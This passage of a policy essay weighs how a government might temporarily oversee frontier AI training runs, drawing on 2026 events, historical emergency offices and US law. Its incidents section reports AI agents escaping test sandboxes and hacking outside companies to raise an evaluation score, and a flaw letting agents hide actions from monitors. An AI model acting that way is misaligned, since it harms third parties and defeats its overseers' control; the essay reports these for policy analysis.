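# Designing temporary central oversight of large AI training runs

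## What temporary central oversight of AI training means

Under temporary central oversight of AI training, a government puts one overseer in charge of monitoring the largest computations that produce AI models, gives it some power to halt them, and fixes in advance when the arrangement ends. The overseer could be a new agency, an existing one with an added duty, or a single appointed official. The idea has drawn most attention in the United States, where most of the companies it would affect are based.

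### Training runs

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers or substantially improves an existing model. In the phase called pretraining, the model processes huge amounts of text and other data and predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the numbers to make the next batch slightly more accurate. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or person scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company can pause one phase and continue the other, so a report that it has "paused training" is ambiguous unless it names the phase.

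Each adjustment takes little computation, but a frontier run repeats it so many times that few organisations can pay for one. Tens of thousands of specialised chips must work together for weeks or months, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. A handful of firms design and make the chips. A government can therefore look for the largest runs by starting from chip sales, data centres and power contracts, which are hard to hide, but it could never find every small model trained on a desktop machine.

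There are also few companies to oversee. President Trump and the industry signed a voluntary safety accord in September 2026. The signatories listed in CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) are the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, which train frontier models, and of Nvidia, which sells the chips. The list leaves out the Chinese developers, and better methods keep lowering the computing a given capability requires. Still, an American overseer watching those five developers would probably see most of the country's largest runs.

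### Watching, licensing and stopping

An overseer that only watches is entitled to information but cannot forbid anything. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a private version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that every frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability) should give outside evaluators standing access much like an employee's, so that they can check the training process as well as the finished model. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

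Licensing reverses the default, so a run may not begin until the overseer approves it. If the overseer does not respond, the effect is the same as a refusal, and the developer suffers from the delay. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, ridiculed Amodei's regulatory ideas as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

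A stop order is a binding government instruction to pause or end a training run or to shut down a model. The run is lawful until the order is issued, so the government has to act first, often on incomplete evidence. Delay in issuing a stop order therefore lets a dangerous run finish, whereas delay in licensing holds up harmless runs.

Real proposals mix these powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. According to Diario TI's summary of the essay, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside testers would need a licence, but a developer could start a run without a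 permit and would have to stop only if the government objected. Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a markedly more capable model could not help to build its successors, except for safety work. Because this rule restricts what a company does with a model after training it, an overseer would need to monitor the company's research as well as its data centres to enforce it.

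### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long series of actions on their own) escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two targets, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged responsibility and said it had intentionally left safeguards off for the evaluation, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests it had wrongly believed were cut off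 from the internet.

OpenAI's later technical report strengthened the case for outside oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that before the break-in, the company already had several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, but missed them or failed to act on them. However, the agents escaped during an evaluation, and an overseer with authority only over training computations would have had no right to examine it.

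In response, OpenAI paused work on its most capable model for a little more than two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic then postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

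In each of these cases the company chose when to stop, for how long, and what would count as fixed. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences, and it closed the ways out they found. Separately, METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A public overseer would need to be able to verify such fixes.

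On July 28, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking Washington to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signers and noted endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers wanted the means to slow down to exist because no company or country can slow the field alone, and whoever slows first loses ground to the rest. They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

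Amodei went further in his September essay and asked for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. When Elon Musk and others called in 2023 for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, Amodei thought it made little sense, since researchers could have learned little about safety from the models of the day. He now thinks they can learn a great deal, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. But in November he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then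 reach that capability first.

### One overseer or several

The most obvious argument for a single overseer is speed. Lau and colleagues describe a piecemeal federal response in July, in which the Treasury led a new clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover, the White House negotiated voluntary standards with the companies, and officials considered a new watchdog. In November the Justice Department added a task force, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), although Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI strategy only a month before. Persuasion's *We Need an AI Regulator* argued that it was unclear who had final authority to issue new rules for AI, and on what basis. Agents that break out of a test can do damage before several agencies have agreed which of them is responsible. One official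 with clear authority could at least telephone the company the same day, and the company would know that it had to obey.

A divided system also leaves gaps. The Justice Department's task force looks for foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, and the Treasury's clearinghouse helps find and fix software flaws. Neither job covers a training run that is dangerous because of what the model itself has learned to do.

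To judge a training run, an overseer has to see company secrets, including training methods, known security holes and perhaps the model's weights, which a thief could copy and use. Each additional agency with access gives thieves another place to steal from. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, in part because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Companies might share more with a single office that had strict clearances, but an office holding every frontier developer's secrets would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services. The need for secrecy is a reason to keep few copies of sensitive material, but not to keep them all in one place.

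That weakness is part of a broader objection. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan and complained that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The partisan site Freedom Bunker reported his criticism in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but the objection is serious. When several agencies share a task, one may catch what another misses. If a sole overseer misjudges a run, nobody corrects the mistake unless a court or the legislature steps in.

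Le Pogam also fears capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Conditions here favour it, since the companies are few and rich and understand their models far better than any ministry does. He expects incumbents to write rules that only firms with large legal teams can meet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, starts from the same commercial interests but concludes that nobody should entrust Anthropic or its rivals with setting the pace, since Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His argument is a stronger objection to bodies close to the industry than to central ones. It would apply to the single standards body that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that he modelled it on the organisation through which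 American brokerage firms regulate themselves. How much capture to expect seems to depend largely on who funds and staffs the office.

There is more evidence for the danger of abuse by the executive. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the government put the company on a national security blacklist, according to Dawn (2026). In June the government invoked export controls against Anthropic's most powerful model. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls this a de facto ban. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Fortune (2026) described the administration as acting "with few rules or transparency". An administration with a grudge could do much more damage if it had a lawful power to stop training.

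Yet officials did all of this without a central overseer, using powers scattered across existing laws. A statute that named one decision-maker and required that person to give reasons could leave less room for abuse than there is now. Amodei wants such a process, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that any process can remove contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would give the government the power anyway, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. The case for a single overseer looks good for urgent decisions, such as a stop order, but fairly weak for slow work like drafting safety standards, where a second agency's disagreement does more good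 than harm.

### The case for an end date

Nobody knows how dangerous the next generation of models will be, or whether rules that seem sensible in 2026 will still seem so two years later. Amodei's change of mind since 2023 shows how quickly a reasonable view can shift. An end date forces the legislature to review the evidence again, whereas a permanent office would continue through inertia. An end date also addresses distrust of government, because people who would never accept a permanent government power over what companies may compute might accept one that ends in two years. Those who worry about the present administration have a particular reason to want the power to expire.

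A more modest argument treats the temporary power as a stopgap. Phil Aroneanu, who directs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns for a halt to all frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good legislation. On this view, the overseer only has to keep matters from getting worse until a permanent law is ready.

But the danger may continue after the overseer's mandate ends. Lifland thinks "many years" of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and his group's modelling suggests that short measures achieve little. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, since the rest of the company's research continues. A mandatory waiting period of 60 to 90 days would, on generous assumptions, put off the full automation of AI research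 by about two months. These estimates deserve some caution, because the group favours a much longer pause and attaches high uncertainty to its waiting-period estimates. If they are even roughly right, though, the mandate of a two-year overseer with only mild powers could expire just as the models became most dangerous.

China complicates the choice of an end date. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. A slowdown of "an extra year or two" would use up that lead unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips held it back, so a government might be unable to extend its overseer's mandate alone without losing the lead. Some legislators reject the temporary approach. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO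 Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The usual compromise is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It deals with a lasting danger only if legislators renew the power while the danger persists and let it lapse once the danger has passed. Whether they do this has to be judged from the historical record.

### The choices in order

A designer must first decide who the overseer is. Persuasion asks whether AI needs a specialised regulator or whether an existing body, such as the National Security Agency or the Commerce Department, could take on the work. The designer must then choose a legal basis, which determines whether a stop order would survive in court. Export controls gave the government quick control over Anthropic's released models in June, but they govern who may receive a technology and do not obviously extend to a training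 run that a company conducts domestically and shares with nobody.

The designer then has to say which runs the rules cover. Most schemes use a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a rule applies, but the July break-in suggests that the rules should also cover testing and internal use of the resulting models. How the office monitors runs depends on how many are covered. It can put people inside the companies if it follows a dozen runs, but has to rely on reports and automatic measurements if it follows hundreds. The end date is the last choice in the sequence, but it affects all the earlier ones. An overseer with two years will probably have to borrow staff and legal powers from agencies that already have them, because hiring experts and writing new rules could take up much of that time.

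## Choosing who is in charge

American newspapers use the word "czar" for three different kinds of official. A coordinator convenes agencies and tries to get them to agree, but cannot give them orders. A directing official can overrule agencies, although the agencies keep their own staff and money. An operator has a budget and a workforce and does the work directly.

These differences are in power over the rest of government, which is easy to confuse with power over companies. If a president lets an official direct the Commerce Department, the official gains only the authority over AI developers that the department already has. A small office that could not direct any agency could still halt a training run if a statute authorized it to.

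### The Roman dictatorship

Rome normally had two consuls, each of whom could block the other. In an emergency the Senate asked a consul to name a dictator for a stated task. The task was usually to fight a war, but some dictators only held elections, and a few drove a ritual nail into a temple wall. The dictator outranked the consuls, who stayed in office under his command, and he reported to nobody. He was supposed to resign when he finished the task, or after six months at the latest.

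According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus beat the Aequi, a neighbouring people, and gave up the dictatorship on the sixteenth day. Livy wrote some four centuries later, and the early stories are partly legend. A less famous story is more useful to a designer. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius, appointed dictator to drive the ritual nail, began raising troops for a war. The tribunes, officials who could block other magistrates, opposed him until he resigned. The surviving accounts record no dictator before the first century BC who used force to stay in office.

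The Romans stopped naming dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after his army had taken the city and both consuls were dead. An interim magistrate passed a law that made Sulla dictator to write laws and restore the state, set no time limit, and approved his acts in advance. Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, then resigned voluntarily within three years. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, mainly to run elections, later took it for a year, then for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. Conspirators murdered him within weeks, and Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the dictatorship.

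Sulla and Caesar broke the six-month limit on Roman dictatorships by having it publicly set aside, backed by soldiers loyal to them. The limit had worked while the consuls, the Senate and the tribunes kept enough power to enforce it. An AI overseer would have no army, but its end date would also hold only if people outside the office could enforce it.

### The war boards

American mobilisation in the First World War began with a coordinator. In July 1917 the Council of National Defense, a cabinet committee, created the War Industries Board to match military orders to factory capacity. The army and navy still did their own buying and could ignore the board. Its first two chairmen left within about six months.

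In March 1918 President Wilson made Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street speculator, chairman of the War Industries Board. Wilson's letter of appointment gave the chairman alone the final decision on everything except prices. Congress then passed the Overman Act, which let Wilson rearrange the executive branch until six months after the war, and in May he made the board a separate agency that answered to him. Baruch still did not control military purchasing. His main power was over priority, the order in which factories and railways served their customers. When carmakers resisted cuts to civilian production, he threatened to cut off their coal, steel and trains, and they gave way.

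It is hard to say how well this worked, because the war ended eight months after Baruch took over, before much American-made heavy weaponry had reached France. But the board itself ended unusually cleanly when Wilson closed it at the end of 1918, seven weeks after the armistice.

In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board by executive order and put Donald Nelson, a Sears executive, in charge. Nelson had more formal authority than Baruch had had. He had general authority over war production and procurement, the other board members could only advise him, and he answered to the president. But he let the War and Navy Departments keep their own contracting, and their officers placed more orders than the economy could fill. They also gave so many orders high priority ratings that a high rating soon guaranteed little.

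Later that year the board's economists calculated that the military's production goals for 1943 far exceeded what American industry could make. General Brehon Somervell, who ran army supply, dismissed the analysis with contempt. The Joint Chiefs eventually cut the goals, and the board replaced priority ratings, which buyers could inflate, with a better system that gave each agency a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its contractors.

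The quarrels continued because Nelson was competing with the military for control of production, so neither side would accept him as the judge. In May 1943 Roosevelt put a new Office of War Mobilization above both and chose James Byrnes to run it. Byrnes had left the Supreme Court the previous autumn to manage economic stabilisation. He had a handful of staff and an office in the White House. He ran no factories and placed no contracts, but he could issue directives that bound the agencies, and everyone knew Roosevelt would back him. He is the clearest example of a directing official among these cases.

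Roosevelt's orders set no calendar date for either office to end. President Truman closed the War Production Board in November 1945 and passed its remaining work to a successor agency. By then Congress had written Byrnes's office into law, made its head subject to Senate confirmation, and set it to expire on June 30, 1947. Truman merged it into another temporary office six months before that date.

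An AI overseer could easily end up in Nelson's position. The Pentagon buys frontier models and has already fought with Anthropic over how it may use the company's models. If the overseer had the same rank as the Pentagon, it would have to negotiate every time it wanted to delay a model the military was waiting for.

### The Manhattan Project

In September 1942 the army put Leslie Groves in charge of building an atomic bomb. His job was to run the programme, which Roosevelt had already approved. A small Military Policy Committee supervised him, and above it were the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and the army chief of staff, George Marshall. The chain of command from Groves to the president was short, and few people in it had time to interfere.

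Groves had little formal power over other agencies, so he pressed them for what he needed. By his own account, within days of taking over he brought Nelson a letter to sign that would let the project assign itself the highest priority rating. Nelson refused. Groves then said he would have to advise the president to abandon the project because the War Production Board would not cooperate, and Nelson signed.

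The project also had ample money. It spent about $2 billion, which the administration concealed in the army's budget with the help of a few congressional leaders. At its peak it employed more than 120,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. It tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took over.

The Manhattan Project had a narrow task but no end date. Its founders had feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, and at the start of 1947 the plants and laboratories went to a permanent, civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members. While the project was secret, almost nobody in Congress could ask whether it should continue. An AI overseer would also need secrecy, for the reasons given earlier, so a designer would have to arrange for some legislators to see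 its work.

### The vaccine programmes

Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced in May 2020, was a partnership between the health and defence departments to develop and buy Covid-19 vaccines. Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, was its chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna ran operations. Both answered to the secretaries of the two departments. The programme used the departments' existing powers and emergency money from Congress. It paid companies to build factories before trials had finished, risking money on vaccines that might fail so that a successful one would be ready at once. It also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to give its suppliers priority over other buyers.

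The Food and Drug Administration authorised two vaccines in December 2020, about seven months after the announcement. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of that year, but distribution was slow and only about 3 million had received a dose. The Biden administration dropped the name but kept a successor group until the end of 2021, when the health department took over its work.

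The operation made Slaoui responsible for getting vaccines made and left the regulator to decide whether they worked. That separation was more necessary because the government hired Slaoui as a contractor, which let him keep shares in his former employer, GlaxoSmithKline. An AI overseer will also want to hire people from the industry, who are likely to own shares in it, but the overseer would do the judging itself.

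Britain's Vaccine Taskforce had an even simpler line of command. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it unpaid for about six months from May 2020 and reported directly to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. The taskforce sat in the business department and had no statute of its own. Ministers approved its purchases through a special panel that could move faster than the usual Treasury process. By the end of the year it had secured access to seven vaccines, and in December Britain became the first country to authorise the Pfizer vaccine after a full clinical trial. Bingham left on schedule, but the taskforce continued for almost two more years, until ministers split its functions between permanent bodies in 2022.

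### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, takes its name from his preferred term for AI. Its chair, Jay Clayton, had been Director of National Intelligence for two months at the time. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes his earlier career as a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, and federal prosecutor in New York.

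The group has three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson heads the Federal Trade Commission. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The vice president and the defence secretary are members, and David Sacks is an outside participant. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

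The Force's access to the head of government compares well with any of the historical cases, but its powers appear limited. Its charter became public through a copy that the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays the Journal's report that the Force is to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, and that officials said industry would remain the main manager of the risks. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the Force has no statutory authority. The reported contents of the charter include no budget and no right to give agencies orders.

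The Force's main task is to write a report within 120 days. Its charter calls for the report to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The report may also consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force adopted its charter on October 15, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, so the report is due by February 12, 2027. The Force also commissioned a separate study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The administration can extend the Force beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to a permanent agency, and neither step needs a vote in Congress.

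The Force has nonetheless behaved at times as if it had more power. Before its first formal meeting, it told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. It was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The leaders added that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". Yet the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, and Clayton will share a working group on the voluntary White House Accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

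On December 3, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Each would also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditor would work for the company that hired it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. A company that missed the December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps public criticism from the president, but no penalty under the accord.

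The Force is therefore a coordinator, though its leaders hold real powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and take them to court, and Michael's department is an important customer. Kupor's agency can let other agencies hire experts faster, which a temporary overseer would badly need. Companies may well obey the Force because of those powers. But each official must use them under his own agency's statutes, and Clayton cannot order Ferguson to open a case.

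Trump could turn Clayton into a directing official like Byrnes with a single executive order, at least over agencies that answer to the president. That would speed up decisions and settle disputes between departments. It would not create a power to stop a training run, because no agency Clayton could direct has clear authority to order one stopped. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that the group will review current law and explore what Congress might do, so the group's report may mention this lack of authority.

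Congress has reason to be sensitive about the arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* reported that some influential Republican senators did not hear of the plan before the announcement. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reported that early counts from the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, so any request for legislation in the report would go to a Congress run by the president's opponents.

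Clayton leans towards speed. He has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and he expects oversight to develop in dialogue with industry, as he thinks it did in finance. That position is defensible for someone charged with keeping the country ahead, but it fits poorly with a power to halt the leading companies' largest projects. Combining the two roles makes the same person promoter and judge, which Operation Warp Speed avoided.

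### What went with success

| Case | Role | Answered to | Main source of leverage | End fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictator | Directing official | Nobody | Military command | End of task, six months at most |
| Baruch, 1918 | Directing official, in part | President | Priority for scarce supplies | Six months after the war |
| Nelson, 1942 | Directing official on paper | President | Priority ratings, later fixed quantities of metal | No date |
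| Byrnes, 1943 | Directing official | President | Binding directives | None at first, then June 1947 |
| Groves, 1942 | Operator | Secretary of War and army chief of staff | Money and top priority | None |
| Warp Speed, 2020 | Operator | Two cabinet secretaries | Advance purchases | None |
| UK Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | Operator | Prime minister | Advance purchases | Chair's term only |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Coordinator | President and chief of staff | Powers its members hold elsewhere | 120 days, extendable |

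In the cases that most people count as successes, the person in charge could give or withhold something others needed. Bingham had orders to place, and Groves had cash and priority. Baruch had no purchasing budget, but he could leave a factory without coal. Nelson's difficulties eased once he controlled quantities of metal as well as priority ratings. The nearest equivalents for AI are advanced chips and electricity. An overseer who could delay a developer's next chip delivery would have a milder tool than a stop order and might use it sooner.

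Access to the head of government also recurs in these cases, and it seems to matter more as a threat than as a channel for advice. Groves got his way with Nelson by threatening to go to Roosevelt. Byrnes rarely needed to go to Roosevelt, because the agencies knew the president would back him.

The successful operators also had narrow tasks. Everyone could tell when a bomb had been built or working vaccines had been bought, while Nelson had to supply a world war and an entire civilian economy. Oversight of training runs falls somewhere in between, because it covers perhaps a dozen runs a year but nothing marks when the danger is over. A designer could narrow the task by asking the overseer to finish specific things, such as a tested system for monitoring runs and a first set of audits, and leaving the rest to permanent law.

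These seven cases from two thousand years are not strong evidence, because people remember them for being dramatic and mostly going well. To learn whether money and access cause success, one would also have to look at offices that had both and failed. One example is Britain's NHS Test and Trace, which traced the contacts of infected people during the same months that the Vaccine Taskforce was working. Its head, Dido Harding, also reported to Johnson, and had a budget of £37 billion over two years, far more than Bingham. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in 2021 that there was no clear evidence the programme had reduced infections. With so few cases, almost any explanation for the difference can fit, such as that Harding's task was broader or that tracing contacts is harder than signing contracts. The vaccine programmes were also lucky that the first vaccines to finish trials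 worked far better than most experts had expected.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that nearly all these bodies existed to speed something up, and the companies involved wanted the contracts. An AI overseer would exist partly to slow something down, against the wishes of companies that stood to lose billions. A stop order for training runs would probably look less like Warp Speed than like the war boards' shutdown orders, which are the closest precedents. In October 1942 Nelson's board ordered most American gold mines to close, to free miners and equipment for more useful metals. The mines closed, and the owners spent years in court seeking compensation.

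### A single official or a board

Congress has often given regulation to commissions of three to seven members with staggered terms. Members from both parties can publish dissents, so outsiders learn when a decision was close. A company that wants to capture the commission has to win over a majority. When one member leaves, the others still know the past decisions and the reasons for them. These are considerable advantages for an office that might accuse a politically connected company of conducting a dangerous training run, or decline to accuse it.

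Critics reply that boards are slow, and the wartime record partly supports them. Both American mobilisations began with committees or shared leadership and moved towards a single head. In 1941 Roosevelt put two men in charge of production, William Knudsen from General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman, and within a year he replaced them with Nelson. But the argument has limits, because Nelson was a single head with broad formal authority and still could not control the military.

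Boards can also stop working, because most need a quorum, a minimum number of members, to decide anything. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022. A temporary AI board without a quorum could be unable to issue an order for its entire mandate, and a hostile president or Senate could cause this by leaving seats empty.

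But a law can divide power between a single official and a board, as American aviation law does. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's or pilot's certificate at once in an emergency. The holder then has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, which has five members, to review whether there really was an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within sixty.

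An AI version might let one official halt a training run immediately, with the order expiring after two or three weeks unless a board confirmed it. The board could also write the safety standards. If the board lost its quorum, the order would expire, which protects companies but could let a dangerous run restart. A statute could send such cases to a court instead. This arrangement costs more than a single office and gives a second group access to secrets, so the board should probably be small. The extra expense seems justified because the power to halt runs is so open to abuse.

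### Appointment and removal

The US Constitution limits how such an official can be appointed. The president must nominate the most senior officers, called principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers without the Senate. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an official acts as a principal officer if no superior in the executive branch can review their decisions. Anyone with final authority over stop orders would therefore need Senate confirmation. An overseer inside a department could avoid confirmation only if a Senate-confirmed superior, such as the Commerce Secretary, could reverse the orders.

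Senate confirmation can take months, which is a long time in a two-year mandate. It is faster to add the duty to someone the Senate has already confirmed. A general statute lets the president delegate his own functions to such officials, which is one practical advantage of choosing people like Clayton and Michael. This works less well for new powers, because the Supreme Court has suggested that duties Congress adds to an existing office should have some connection with what the office already does. Policing domestic companies has little to do with the job of the head of the intelligence agencies, and the law restricts those agencies' work inside the United States for good reason. Choosing a Commerce Department official would be easier to defend.

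Removal matters more for independence. Congress has often tried to protect regulators by letting the president dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). But in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) it rejected the same protection for a single agency director with significant executive power, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) it applied that rule to the regulator of the big mortgage companies. The president could therefore almost certainly dismiss a lone AI overseer who had the power to stop training runs, even without the cause required by statute.

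Board members' protection from dismissal has been weakening. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, an interim order of May 2025, the Court let the president keep two dismissed members of labour and employment boards out of office while their cases continued, and indicated that the Federal Reserve was a special case. That September it did the same with Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. At the argument in December 2025, most of the justices seemed ready to side with the president. The judgment in *Trump v. Slaughter* matters a great deal for a board but hardly affects a single official, whose position *Seila Law* had already settled. A prudent drafter would design a board that would still be useful if the president could dismiss its members at will.

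That means relying on safeguards other than job security. A statute could require the overseer to give written reasons for each decision to issue or lift a stop order, and to send them to designated committees of Congress. Companies could have a right to a fast court hearing. A duty to notify Congress before the overseer is dismissed would be easy to add but weak by itself. In January 2025 Trump dismissed around seventeen inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, without the 30 days' notice that the law required. A court later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

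A temporary office also has to plan for its head leaving early. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, an acting official can usually fill an empty Senate-confirmed post for 210 days, and longer once the president has sent the Senate a nomination. In a two-year office, 210 days is more than a quarter of the term, and the Senate may never have considered the acting head for the job. The statute should name the deputy who takes over, and should say whether an acting head can issue stop orders alone or needs the board's agreement.

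## Choosing the legal basis and the power to stop a run

An American official who wants to halt a domestic training run needs either legal authority or a company that agrees to stop voluntarily. Existing law offers three possible sources of authority: emergency economic powers, the Defense Production Act and export controls. Congress wrote none of them with training runs in mind, and a fourth option is for it to pass a new statute. The four options differ in their trigger (the event or decision that brings an emergency power into force), in what they let the government do about a run inside the United States, and in how they end.

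### The president acting alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most US steel mills to keep them running as steelworkers prepared to strike. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief because no statute authorized the seizure. The steel companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, partly because Congress had considered such a seizure power in 1947 and decided against it.

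American judges still work from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the steel case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. Where Congress has been silent, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on the circumstances. A stop order for a training run would fall into that zone today. The steel case suggests that the president would probably lose, since Truman lost even with a war under way, a product the army needed and a strike hours away. A lawyer defending a stop order would have to argue that the emergency was at least as pressing, perhaps by citing a secret test result.

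### A declared emergency

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the usual basis for American sanctions. The president invokes it by declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat. He can then block, prohibit or restrict certain foreign-related transactions, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026).

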